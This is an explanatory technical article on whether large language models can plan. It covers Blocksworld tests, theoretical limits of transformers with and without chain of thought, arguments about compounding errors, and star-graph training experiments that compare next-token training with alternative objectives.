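# Planning and deliberate reasoning in large language models, and what reinforcement learning adds

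## What planning means here and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In the plainest sense used in artificial intelligence research, planning means finding a course of action that leads from the present situation to a chosen goal. Since 2022 researchers have argued over whether a text predictor can plan. The argument changed in 2024, when developers began to add a further stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program checks the answers. The question matters in practice because companies now use language models to build agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight.

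### Four blocks on a table

Much of the dispute has involved a toy problem called Blocksworld. Coloured blocks sit on a table or on each other. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing sits on top of it. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) gave language models these rules in plain English, followed by one solved example and a new arrangement to solve. In one task, the red block stands on the blue one and the yellow block stands on the orange one. The goal is to have orange on red. Four moves achieve this: lift yellow off orange, put yellow on the table, pick up orange, and set it on red.

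One way to find those moves is to work back from the goal. Orange has to end up on red, so the hand must pick up orange. It can do that only when nothing is on orange, so yellow has to come off first. Red is already clear and can stay where it is.

Another way is to copy the pattern of the solved example. In the example, blue sat on orange and the goal was to put orange on blue, so the solution began by moving blue to the table. Blue was both the block in the way and the destination. In the new task, yellow is in the way and red is the destination, so anyone who copies the pattern has to guess which of blue's roles mattered.

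OpenAI's GPT-4 took yellow down, then took red down, and then put orange on red. The plan works, though taking red down added two unnecessary moves. The example did the same to the block it was stacking onto, so the extra moves look a lot like copying. But a model that plans poorly could have written the same six lines, and we can't tell from one answer which happened.

### Reactive and proactive

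Reactive completion means choosing each step because it fits the text so far. The goal affects the output only in the way any other sentence in the prompt does. A system plans proactively when it represents the goal, chooses steps because they lead to it, and revises steps that fail. A system can meet this definition without being conscious or wanting anything.

A tester can check each part. If the blocks stay as they are but the goal changes to blue on yellow, a planner's first move should switch from lifting yellow to lifting red. If the tester reports an unexpected change halfway through, as in one of the *PlanBench* tests, a planner should make a new plan. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) described how his group at Arizona State University had also disguised the names of the blocks and actions. Renaming doesn't change the puzzle's structure, so it makes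 no difference to a conventional planning program, but it makes half-remembered solutions much harder to use.

Planning is harder when parts of a goal interfere with each other. Suppose block C sits on A, with B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Someone who starts with "A on B" will move C aside and put A on B, which seems right at the time, but will then have to take A off again to move B onto C.

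Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, formalized this kind of trap as a difference between greedy choice and planning. Let r(s, a) be a score for taking action a in situation s. A greedy system picks the action with the highest immediate score, while a planner picks the first action of the sequence with the highest total score, r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … up to the end. Wang and colleagues argue that planning requires a system to look ahead, let later outcomes change the value of earlier choices, and commit only to the next action before planning again.

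Their formal distinction is useful, but they also classify ordinary step-by-step reasoning by language models as greedy because, they argue, it selects whatever step seems locally plausible. Whether a model reasons this way should be tested rather than settled by definition. A model can write out two possible moves, follow each for a while and drop the worse one. If its choice depends on that comparison, it is using lookahead. The definition of proactive planning applies whether the work happens in writing or inside the network.

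Latent planning is planning inside the network, with no written plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal representation of a future word or concept that causes the model to produce that word later and shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits. They set these conditions because it is easy to mistake other internal activity for planning. For example, if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an observer could probably read future numbers off its internal activity, even though the task needs no planning.

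Planning also requires more than knowing a lot about plans. Kambhampati distinguishes knowledge of actions and standard recipes from the ability to combine them into a plan that will work when its parts compete with each other. His example is a wedding plan, which can look complete until someone tries to carry it out directly.

### How a model learns and how it writes

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) equated ten trillion tokens with 7.5 trillion words, which is about three quarters of a word per token.

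In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers feed a model an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. This produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

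During this training the model always sees the correct text up to the point of prediction, whatever it would have written itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. For a prompt p and a correct response made of tokens r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, set it out, training maximises

log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, r₁) + log P(r₃ | p, r₁, r₂) + …

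where P(r₂ | p, r₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token once it has seen the prompt and the correct first token.

In the blocks example, once the text contains "unstack the yellow block", the colour in the next line, "put down the … block", is trivial to predict, since it is the block in the hand. The colour in the first line is hard to predict, since yellow is right only because of what has to happen two moves later. A task with a token like that is a lookahead task. The training sum gives such a token the same weight as any other.

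When the model writes, it has to continue its own text instead of text known to be correct. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. In plain generation it cannot delete anything. It can write that the last line was a mistake, but the mistake remains part of the input for the tokens that follow. This mismatch between learning from correct text and continuing its own is called exposure bias, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how it can lead to a cascade of errors.

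A standard model also performs a fixed number of computational steps for each token, however hard the choice. A chain of thought eases this limit by having the model write intermediate steps before its answer ("orange must go on red, yellow is on orange, so yellow comes off first"). Each additional token adds computation and becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can use earlier steps to work out later ones.

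Developers can also continue training the model on worked solutions with the same next-token method, which is called supervised fine-tuning, or imitation. The solutions may come from people or from a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's solutions is called distillation. In both cases the model learns from attempts it didn't produce, and if those attempts contain no mistakes, they don't show it how to correct one.

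Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts instead. The model is given a problem and writes several complete attempts, called rollouts. A verifier accepts or rejects each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the accepted kind more likely. For Blocksworld, the verifier could be a short program that carries out the moves and checks where the blocks end up. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the simplest form, the reward depends only on the outcome of the whole attempt, so the choice of yellow in the first line becomes more or less likely depending on that outcome, and nobody has to supply an example solution. An obvious weakness is that the method can reward only what the model happens to try. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat Blocksworld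 as a map on which every arrangement of blocks is a place and every legal move is a road. Imitation trains the model on a fixed set of routes, while reinforcement learning has the model find routes itself. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models.

### What "language models cannot plan" might mean

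People who say that language models cannot plan may mean any of three things, and they often mean more than one at once.

They may mean that the network cannot compute a plan however it is trained, which we can call the architecture version of the claim. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport described models like GPT-4 as static systems in which information flows one way, with no ability to iterate or explore. He concluded that neither size nor more intense training would give them true planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) based their argument on computation time. A model takes no longer to produce its next token when asked whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms than when asked an easy question, even though no fixed amount of work is always enough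 to answer the theorem question.

A reader commenting on Newport's essay objected that although each token comes from a single pass through the network, the system adds that token to its input and runs again. This creates a loop, so a model can write a plan and then follow it. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that asking for step-by-step work, or training on it, changes the original task. That is true, but it defends only a claim about models that don't write out intermediate steps, and few people who use a model want to stop it from doing so. If the architecture rules out planning even when a model can write out those steps, planning has to come from a different kind of network or from a separate search program.

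The training version makes a more modest claim, that the network might be able to plan but next-token prediction doesn't teach it to. Kambhampati calls what models learn instead "approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild likely continuations from patterns in their training text without searching for a solution. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave a general reason to expect something like this. They argued that a system's abilities reflect the problem that shaped it, much as birds that live off buried seeds have unusually good spatial memory. A model shaped by predicting internet text should therefore do better when the right answer is also a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. They deliberately left later training stages out of their analysis because next-word prediction took up far more of the training. That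 was reasonable for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it is less safe for models that have since gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

Bachmann and Nagarajan propose a specific mechanism for the training version. They argue that in a lookahead task, teacher forcing reveals so much of the answer that the model can fit the later tokens by a shortcut, leaving too little signal to learn the crucial early token. If this version is right, the remedy is different training, which makes reinforcement learning directly relevant.

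The final version concerns execution, where the model forms a good plan but fails to carry it out. In the block task, such a model would correctly write that yellow must come off first and then lift red. LeCun has the best-known argument of this sort. If every token has a chance e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.01 and n at 200, that is about 13%. The formula assumes that errors can't be corrected and that every token is equally risky. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that it also assumes the model has already learned to predict each next step well. If so, a program that catches errors and backtracks might still get a good plan from the model. LeCun used the formula in the same lecture as the complaint about fixed computation per token, which concerns architecture rather than execution.

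Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. For someone booking a flight, the plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose on cost and travel time. Execution is doing all that without losing track. One way to test execution separately is to give the model a finished plan and see how far it gets. Without a test like this, it is hard to tell why a task failed, because, as *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out, an agent may abandon a good plan or faithfully follow a bad one.

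All three versions of the claim date from 2022 to 2024, and the critics were writing about particular models. Kambhampati's group began with GPT-3 in the summer of 2022. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) covered GPT-3, its instruction-following variant InstructGPT and the open model BLOOM, and the group moved on to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 during 2023. When Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "LLMs cannot plan themselves", the models they listed included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro. LeCun said that language models "can't plan their answer" in a lecture in March 2024. OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model to learn long reasoning through reinforcement learning, came out that September. What the newer models are doing when they write their chains of thought is still disputed, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*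 (July 2026) called the science "far from settled". Whether any version of the claim holds for these models is an open question, and each version needs separate evidence.

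## Theory on what a word-by-word predictor can plan

Mathematics can settle part of this dispute before anyone trains a model. Theorists study what a network of a given architecture could compute with the best possible weights, and how fast the chance of a correct answer falls as the answer gets longer. Critics and defenders of language models both rely on such results, and both have overstated them.

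### How much a single pass can compute

Newport based his argument about architecture on puzzles that GPT-4 had failed, some of them in tests by a Microsoft team. One puzzle was to change a single number on the left side of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 so that the total became 106. Changing the 4 to a 6 adds the required 14, but GPT-4 got it wrong. When asked for a poem whose last line was its first line backwards, it opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end on nonsense. Newport argued that both puzzles require simulating the future, and that a network in which information flows only one way can't do that.

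The formal version of his argument concerns the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from the text so far (the attention step) and then does a small calculation on the result. All positions do this at the same time, so a longer prompt adds calculations that run in parallel without increasing the number of steps that run one after another.

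Theorists compare a transformer's single pass with circuits made of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, where a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input. To show that a transformer's single pass stays inside TC⁰, theorists replace each piece of arithmetic in a layer with a small constant-depth circuit, using majority gates for the averages, and then stack the circuits. The total depth stays constant because the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with roughly log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is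 enough to count positions.

Tracking a ball under shuffled cups seems to need more. The ball starts under the second of five cups in a row, and the cups in positions 2 and 4 are swapped, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 3 and 5 again. The ball goes to position 4, then to 1, stays there, moves to 3 and ends at 5. Swapping 3 and 5 left the ball in place the first time and moved it the second time, because the effect of a swap depends on where the ball is. A finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and updates its state after each symbol, can track the ball through a list of swaps of any length. With five cups, the puzzle is already as hard as any that a finite automaton can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, point out that a transformer that answers at once cannot simulate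 every finite automaton, unless TC⁰ equals a class that theorists believe to be larger.

Planning runs into the same limit. A planner given a list of the roads on a map has to work out whether any route leads from the start to the goal. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives evidence that a transformer of bounded depth can't decide this directly, again assuming that certain complexity classes differ. That assumption is a conjecture, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Some limits don't depend on this conjecture. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved the first such limits for transformers with several layers in 2024. These limits depend on how much information each layer can carry.

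All of this applies to a model that has to answer immediately. If it can write "4, 1, 1, 3, 5" as it goes, each new token depends only on the last position and the next swap, which takes a small, fixed amount of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much these written steps add. When the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length (about 10 steps for 1,000 symbols), the model gains little, and they could not find a concrete problem where it helps. One step per symbol is enough to simulate any automaton. If the number of steps grows as the square of the input length, a transformer can decide whether a route exists, and with polynomially many steps it can solve exactly the problems in P.

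In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves back and forth along a tape, reading and overwriting symbols. A language model can't overwrite its text, but it can get the same effect by writing down each move and each symbol. To read the tape, it adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, finds the machine's last visit there, and looks up the symbol written then.

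Other results support this. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues with showing, also in 2023, that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises Li and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) as showing that written steps let a network of constant depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes networks that get extra steps without using words, by running the same layers repeatedly before they write anything.

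So Newport's description applies to the choice of a single token, but not to a model that writes out its work. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a polynomial number of steps can still be far too many to run on a large model in practice.

### Do errors have to add up?

LeCun's formula for the chance that a text of n tokens contains no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per token. When e is 1%, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the decay as a half-life of roughly 0.69/e tokens, which is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%. At that rate of decay, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens needs an error rate of about one in 14,000 to have an even chance of containing no errors. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a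 major redesign)" in his 2024 slides. According to the trade news site PPC Land, he still called these models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025.

Nobody disputes the algebra, but Miranda points out that it applies only if the error rate stays constant along the text, the errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has conceded that independence is a strong assumption.

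The error rate is surely not constant. In the blocks task, the colour in the first line is a real decision and most of what follows is routine. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, turn this into a formula with two error rates. If k of the n tokens are key decisions, the chance of a correct text is about

(1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_non, the error rate on all the other tokens, is close to zero. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context.

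Concentrating the errors on key tokens does not by itself slow the decay. If a 200-token text has an average error rate of 1% and all the errors fall on its 18 key tokens, each key token fails 11% of the time. The chance of a flawless text is then 12%, slightly worse than the 13% that LeCun's formula gives. The decay slows only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, and that it may even stop growing. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text, their number grows in proportion to its length and the decay is exponential again. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the error rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

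If errors aren't independent, the formula can underestimate or overestimate how many texts will be error-free. It underestimates when errors cluster in a few texts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on long repetitive tasks, where accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then fell faster than exponentially.

The assumption that errors are permanent is both the most important and the weakest. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds it into its definitions by measuring the distance between the model's text and a reference text, and assuming that further tokens never bring the two closer. That suits a task such as copying out a document, but not reasoning, where a model can write a wrong line, correct it and still reach the right answer. It doesn't even suit Blocksworld, where GPT-4 reached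 the goal despite making needless moves with the red block.

Miranda suggests a model with recovery, in which the text is either on track or off track. At each step it goes off track with probability e and comes back with probability r. As the text gets longer, the chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r). With e at 1% and r at 10%, that is 91%, whereas LeCun's formula gives 13% at 200 tokens and practically zero at 2,000. These figures are only illustrative, since Miranda offers the model as a hypothesis to test and gives no measurements. LeCun's formula applies in full to a language model that never notices its mistakes, because r is then zero, but if the language model checks its work, or has a program to check it, its chance of being on track may not decay at all.

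Developers can also lower e. In a second essay, *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) guesses that the leading companies have done this through scale and heavy further training, so that the usable length, about 1/e tokens, now exceeds what most users need. The evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to supervise nearly every step, and by 2026 long runs of steps had become routine. Either fewer errors or better recovery would produce that change, so we can't tell from it which one happened.

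### The chain rule and models that score whole texts

LeCun's redesign would drop next-token probabilities in favour of energy-based models. Such a model gives a single score to a complete answer, so it can judge the first move by how the plan turns out. Defenders of next-token prediction reply that nothing has to change, because of a textbook identity called the chain rule of probability:

P(r₁, r₂, r₃ | p) = P(r₁ | p) · P(r₂ | p, r₁) · P(r₃ | p, r₁, r₂)

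The same holds for any number of tokens. A planner who always solves the four-block task in the fewest moves begins every solution by lifting yellow, so the correct probability of "yellow" in the first line is 1. A model with the correct probability at every position would write exactly what the planner writes. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who are critics of next-token training, accept that for any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor matches it.

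Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out what those next-token probabilities must contain. An energy-based model gives each complete answer a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is its total score. Suppose that R is a sum of scores r, one for each token. The matching next-token predictor then has to score token a after text s as

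q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s, a)

where V(s, a) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over all the tokens that could come next. Each of those q values contains a V of its own, and so on to the end of the text. V therefore sums up every possible future.

For example, suppose lifting red scores 1 and lifting yellow scores 0, perhaps because red looks more like the solved example. After yellow, one continuation reaches the goal and scores 3, and the other scores 0. After red, both continuations score 0. A predictor that used only the immediate scores would choose yellow 27% of the time. Adding V brings the total to 3.05 for yellow and 1.69 for red, which raises the probability of yellow to 80%. Scoring the four complete plans directly gives the same 80%.

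Next-token scores can be converted exactly into whole-text scores and back, but converting back takes far more computation. The first conversion takes work proportional to the length of the text. The reverse requires summing over all possible texts, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them.

Reinforcement learning can only approximate that harder conversion. In one common form, it rewards whole answers and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Blondel and colleagues note that the ideal result is an energy-based model, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward). Training then tries to make a next-token predictor match that ideal.

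Ordinary training on example texts doesn't need the explicit conversion. Blondel and colleagues prove that teacher forcing and whole-text training have the same best solution, and in experiments with tiny models both methods reached the same minimum. Their proof works "in function space", meaning it assumes the model can store a separate, freely chosen number for every possible context. A real network has to compute those numbers from shared weights, so, as Blondel and colleagues acknowledge, it must both score the next token and estimate the value of all possible futures while seeing only the past.

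Suppose a model must give a ball's final position after a list of swaps, without writing out any working. The chain rule guarantees that a correct next-token probability exists, and it is 1 for the right position. But if the usual conjectures hold, no transformer of fixed depth can compute it in one pass for a long enough list of swaps.

### Why training may miss a plan that the network could represent

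Even when some setting of the weights would produce the plan, training still has to find it. Suppose a solution to the blocks task is 50 tokens long, and a model predicts every token perfectly except the first colour, where it guesses between yellow and red. The model starts with the wrong move half the time, but its total loss is only log 2, or 0.69, which averages 0.014 per token. Because this average is already close to zero, training puts little pressure on the model to fix the one token that required planning.

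Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing makes this worse, because the revealed part of the answer gives the model shortcuts. Blondel and colleagues respond that the problem is the difficulty of reaching the best solution, not the training objective itself. The two positions are closer than they sound, because one concerns where the lowest point of the loss is and the other concerns whether training reaches it. Either way, a model that never reaches that point won't plan.

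Another gap would remain even with better optimisation, because the best solution to next-token training reproduces the training text, including its mistakes. A model that perfectly predicted careless planners would write careless plans. Reinforcement learning changes what counts as the best solution, from the most likely text to the text that earns the reward.

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) accept the result of Blondel and colleagues and ask why models still look short-sighted in use. They suggest that a prompt written by a person is slightly foreign to the model, so its first plan is uncertain and shifts as its own text accumulates. To test this, they had two small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, write lists of 60 random human heights, and tried to predict later numbers from the models' internal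 activity. Predictions of numbers far ahead were poor. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

That is weak evidence of planning. The models always chose the most likely token, which can produce lists with predictable, repeating patterns. Yan and colleagues also fitted thousands of internal values to only 69 lists per model, so the result could be due to chance.

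In their second, more direct test, they gave the models 64 numbers from a bell curve and had them continue the series. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but the average was 9.4 when it continued from its own earlier output. Qwen showed no statistically significant difference between the two averages at any of the seven means they tried. Early tokens may well be less reliable than later ones in some models, but the cause is unknown.

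### From proofs to trained models

An impossibility proof covers every setting of the weights. If a single pass can't follow a cup puzzle of every length, no training method, including reinforcement learning, will change that. But reinforcement learning can change how many steps a model writes and how well it uses them.

The same proof doesn't show that a network must fail at any particular length. A shortcut for the cup puzzle is to work out what each pair of neighbouring swaps does to all five positions, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. Ten rounds cover 1,024 swaps. A network that used a few layers for each round could handle a thousand swaps in one pass, even though it would fail on some longer list. The left side of Newport's equation has only four numbers, so the depth limit can't explain why GPT-4 got it wrong.

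*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* recounts a 2021 test in which researchers trained a model with six billion weights to answer school mathematics problems without intermediate steps. Its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The paper attributes the drop to the limits of a single pass. But a theorem about inputs of unlimited length doesn't show that a single pass can't handle the few steps a school problem takes. The model may just not have learned to carry out within its layers the steps it had learned to write out.

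Possibility proofs have the opposite weakness. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, which shows that suitable weights exist but not that training on text would ever produce them. Their construction also uses an idealised form of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that later work extended the result to the kind of attention that real models use, but this still doesn't show that training would produce such weights. They call relating such proofs to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. For now, the surest way to find out whether a network learns a plan from next-token training is to train one on a task with a short, known solution and examine what it learns.

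## Training experiments in which small models fail to look ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested their claim about teacher forcing on a puzzle so easy that the training would be the most likely cause of any failure. The puzzle is to find a path through a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges).

### One choice and no further turns

The graph looks like a star. Several arms run outward from a central node, and they never branch or meet. The model receives all the edges in random order, the number of the central node and the number of the node at the tip of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to that tip. A star with two arms might look like this:

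7 → 25 → 18 → 9

7 → 12 → 31 → 4

If the goal is 9, the training text is

31 4 | 7 25 | 12 31 | 18 9 | 7 12 | 25 18 / 7 9 = 7 25 18 9

In each pair, the node nearer the centre comes first. The start and the goal come after the slash. Everything up to the equals sign is the prompt, and the model learns to predict only the path that follows.

The model copies the 7 from the prompt. The 18 is easy during training because teacher forcing supplies the correct 25, and only one edge in the list starts with 25. The 9 follows from the 18 in the same way. The 25 is harder because two edges start with 7, and neither shows which arm leads to 9. To choose 25, the model has to trace the path back from the goal: 9 comes from 18, and 18 comes from 25. Tracing backward involves no choices, since no node has more than one edge leading into it. So only the 25 requires lookahead, and that lookahead is one simple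 look-up repeated a few times.

### Why training misses the first step

Bachmann and Nagarajan call copying from the edge list the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was watching its trainer's face for a cue to stop. In the star task, the cue is the previous node of the correct path. Because the shortcut takes only one look-up, they expect the model to learn it early in training. After that, the model predicts 18 and 9 almost perfectly, so it learns almost nothing more from them. Losing that training signal matters because 18 and 9 are also the intermediate steps of the backward trace that leads to 25.

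The network has only the error on 25 left to learn from. Suppose the trace takes l steps and the network could perform any of C operations at each one, such as "find this node in the list and take the number to its left". If one step is wrong, the trace ends up at an arbitrary node and the answer is no better than a guess. Only one of the Cˡ combinations works, and the error doesn't show when a combination is close to correct. With ten candidate operations, five steps give 100,000 combinations and twenty steps give 10²⁰.

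This count assumes that the network learns each step separately. All the steps are the same operation, so a network that tends to reuse one operation would have only C possibilities to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan mention this exception. They present their argument as an intuition without a formal proof, so the argument needs experimental support.

### What the networks learned

For each star shape, the training set had 200,000 examples, with node numbers drawn at random from 0 to 99. G(5,5) means a star with five arms, each a path of five nodes counting the centre. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs and differed only in their numbering and edge order.

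The experiments used three networks. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer that started from random weights. GPT-2 Large is a 36-layer transformer that OpenAI had pre-trained on text. Mamba, which also started from random weights, has a different architecture that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. Each network trained until it fitted the training examples perfectly, if it could. The networks that needed less compute made up to 500 passes through the data, in case the ability to look ahead appeared late.

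All three networks did about as well as someone who picks an arm at random and follows it to the end. With two arms, they found the right path 48% to 50% of the time, whether the path had five nodes or twenty. With five arms they scored 19% to 20%, and with ten arms 8% to 10%. With twenty arms they had trouble fitting even the training data, and two of them got no test paths right.

To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained networks a randomly chosen first step. On every shape with up to ten arms, the networks followed the arm it started outward at least 95% of the time, even when it led away from the goal. When given the correct first step, GPT-Mini completed even 40-node paths almost without error, so compounding errors can't explain the failure.

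They then had the networks write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. GPT-2 Large scored above 99% on every shape, including the one with twenty arms, and the other two scored at least 96% on every shape with up to ten arms. Writing the path backwards takes only one look-up per token, so success shows that the networks can learn the look-up, but not that they can do several in a row before writing anything.

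Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by replacing the earlier answer tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. They call this teacherless training. GPT-2 Large scored about 98% or better on G(2,5), G(2,10), G(5,5) and G(10,5), but zero on G(2,20) and G(20,5). On G(5,5) it learned the nodes near the goal first and the earlier ones later, as it would if it were learning to trace the path backwards. GPT-Mini succeeded only on G(2,5) and Mamba failed on every graph, because without the shortcut most of these networks couldn't fit the training examples.

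GPT-2 Large could therefore compute the first step within a single pass, but ordinary training didn't teach it to. This is good evidence for the training version of the claim that language models cannot plan, at least for this task. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) replicated the basic failure, with chance-level accuracy on star graphs of several sizes. It also described the same sequence, in which the model first learns the later nodes through the shortcut and then has no help learning the first node.

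### Does more supervision repair the task?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, accepted the failure but disputed the explanation. Frydenlund trained small 8-layer transformers from scratch and generated new graphs throughout training, up to 100 million per run, so the networks couldn't memorise a fixed set. Ordinary next-token training still failed in all 40 runs, including some on star graphs with only nine nodes.

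Several small changes made the task learnable with teacher forcing still in place. One hid or scrambled some of the earlier answer tokens, whereas teacherless training removes all of them. Another named a random node on the correct arm as the goal during training, whereas the original task always names the tip. Frydenlund also mixed arms of different lengths and, in another experiment, trained mostly on branching trees before testing on stars. The best variant of each change worked in all five runs on both G(2,5) and G(3,5).

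Frydenlund argues that all of these changes give the network easier versions of the same problem. If the goal is 18 instead of 9, the network has to trace back only one step to reach 25. Once it can do that, learning to trace back two steps is a small extension, and it no longer has to find the right combination of operations all at once. Random goals and mixed lengths leave the Clever Hans shortcut fully available, yet the networks still learned the task. The shortcut therefore can't be the whole problem with the original task, which also lacks easy examples to build on.

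Some kinds of extra supervision don't help. In one experiment, the network had to list each arm's first node with its tip before writing the path, and only four of 80 runs succeeded. The networks learned to list the first nodes in numerical order, but even after writing a first node down, they could only guess which tip belonged to it. Matching a tip to a given first node involves no choice between arms, so Frydenlund concluded that the core difficulty is reconstructing an arm rather than planning.

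Whether the task tests planning depends on what counts as planning. Following an arm to its end before choosing the first step is lookahead in the plainest sense. But Frydenlund is right that the task is little evidence of how well a model weighs competing plans, since a network that can't follow a short chain can't reach the point of comparing them. Some of the difficulty comes from the shuffled order of the edges. When Frydenlund listed each arm's edges in outward order, still mixed in with those of the other arms, ordinary training succeeded in every run on G(2,5), G(3,5), G(4,5) and G(2,7).

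Frydenlund calls the broader case against next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". "Extremely limited" seems more accurate, because the repairs soon fail as the star graphs grow. Hiding contiguous stretches of the answer worked in four of five runs on G(2,7), two of five on G(2,9) and none on G(2,12). Frydenlund suspects that graphs containing closer copies of the main problem would scale better, but left that to future work.

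### Training objectives that reach past the next token

Other researchers have changed what the network has to predict. *Looking beyond the next token* makes the smallest change, keeping next-token prediction but editing the training text. In some examples, it inserts a later piece of the path between two markers just after the start node. In the two-arm star, the answer might become 7, then 18 between markers, then 25, 18 and 9. The network now has to predict 18 before it has seen 25, so it can't copy 18 from the edge that starts with 25. Pre-trained models trained this way solved G(2,5), G(5,5) and G(20,5) perfectly, even when they wrote the path with no inserted piece. On G(2,10), they were still guessing unless they first wrote a later piece of the path themselves, in effect a very short chain of thought. This raised the better variant's accuracy to 91%.

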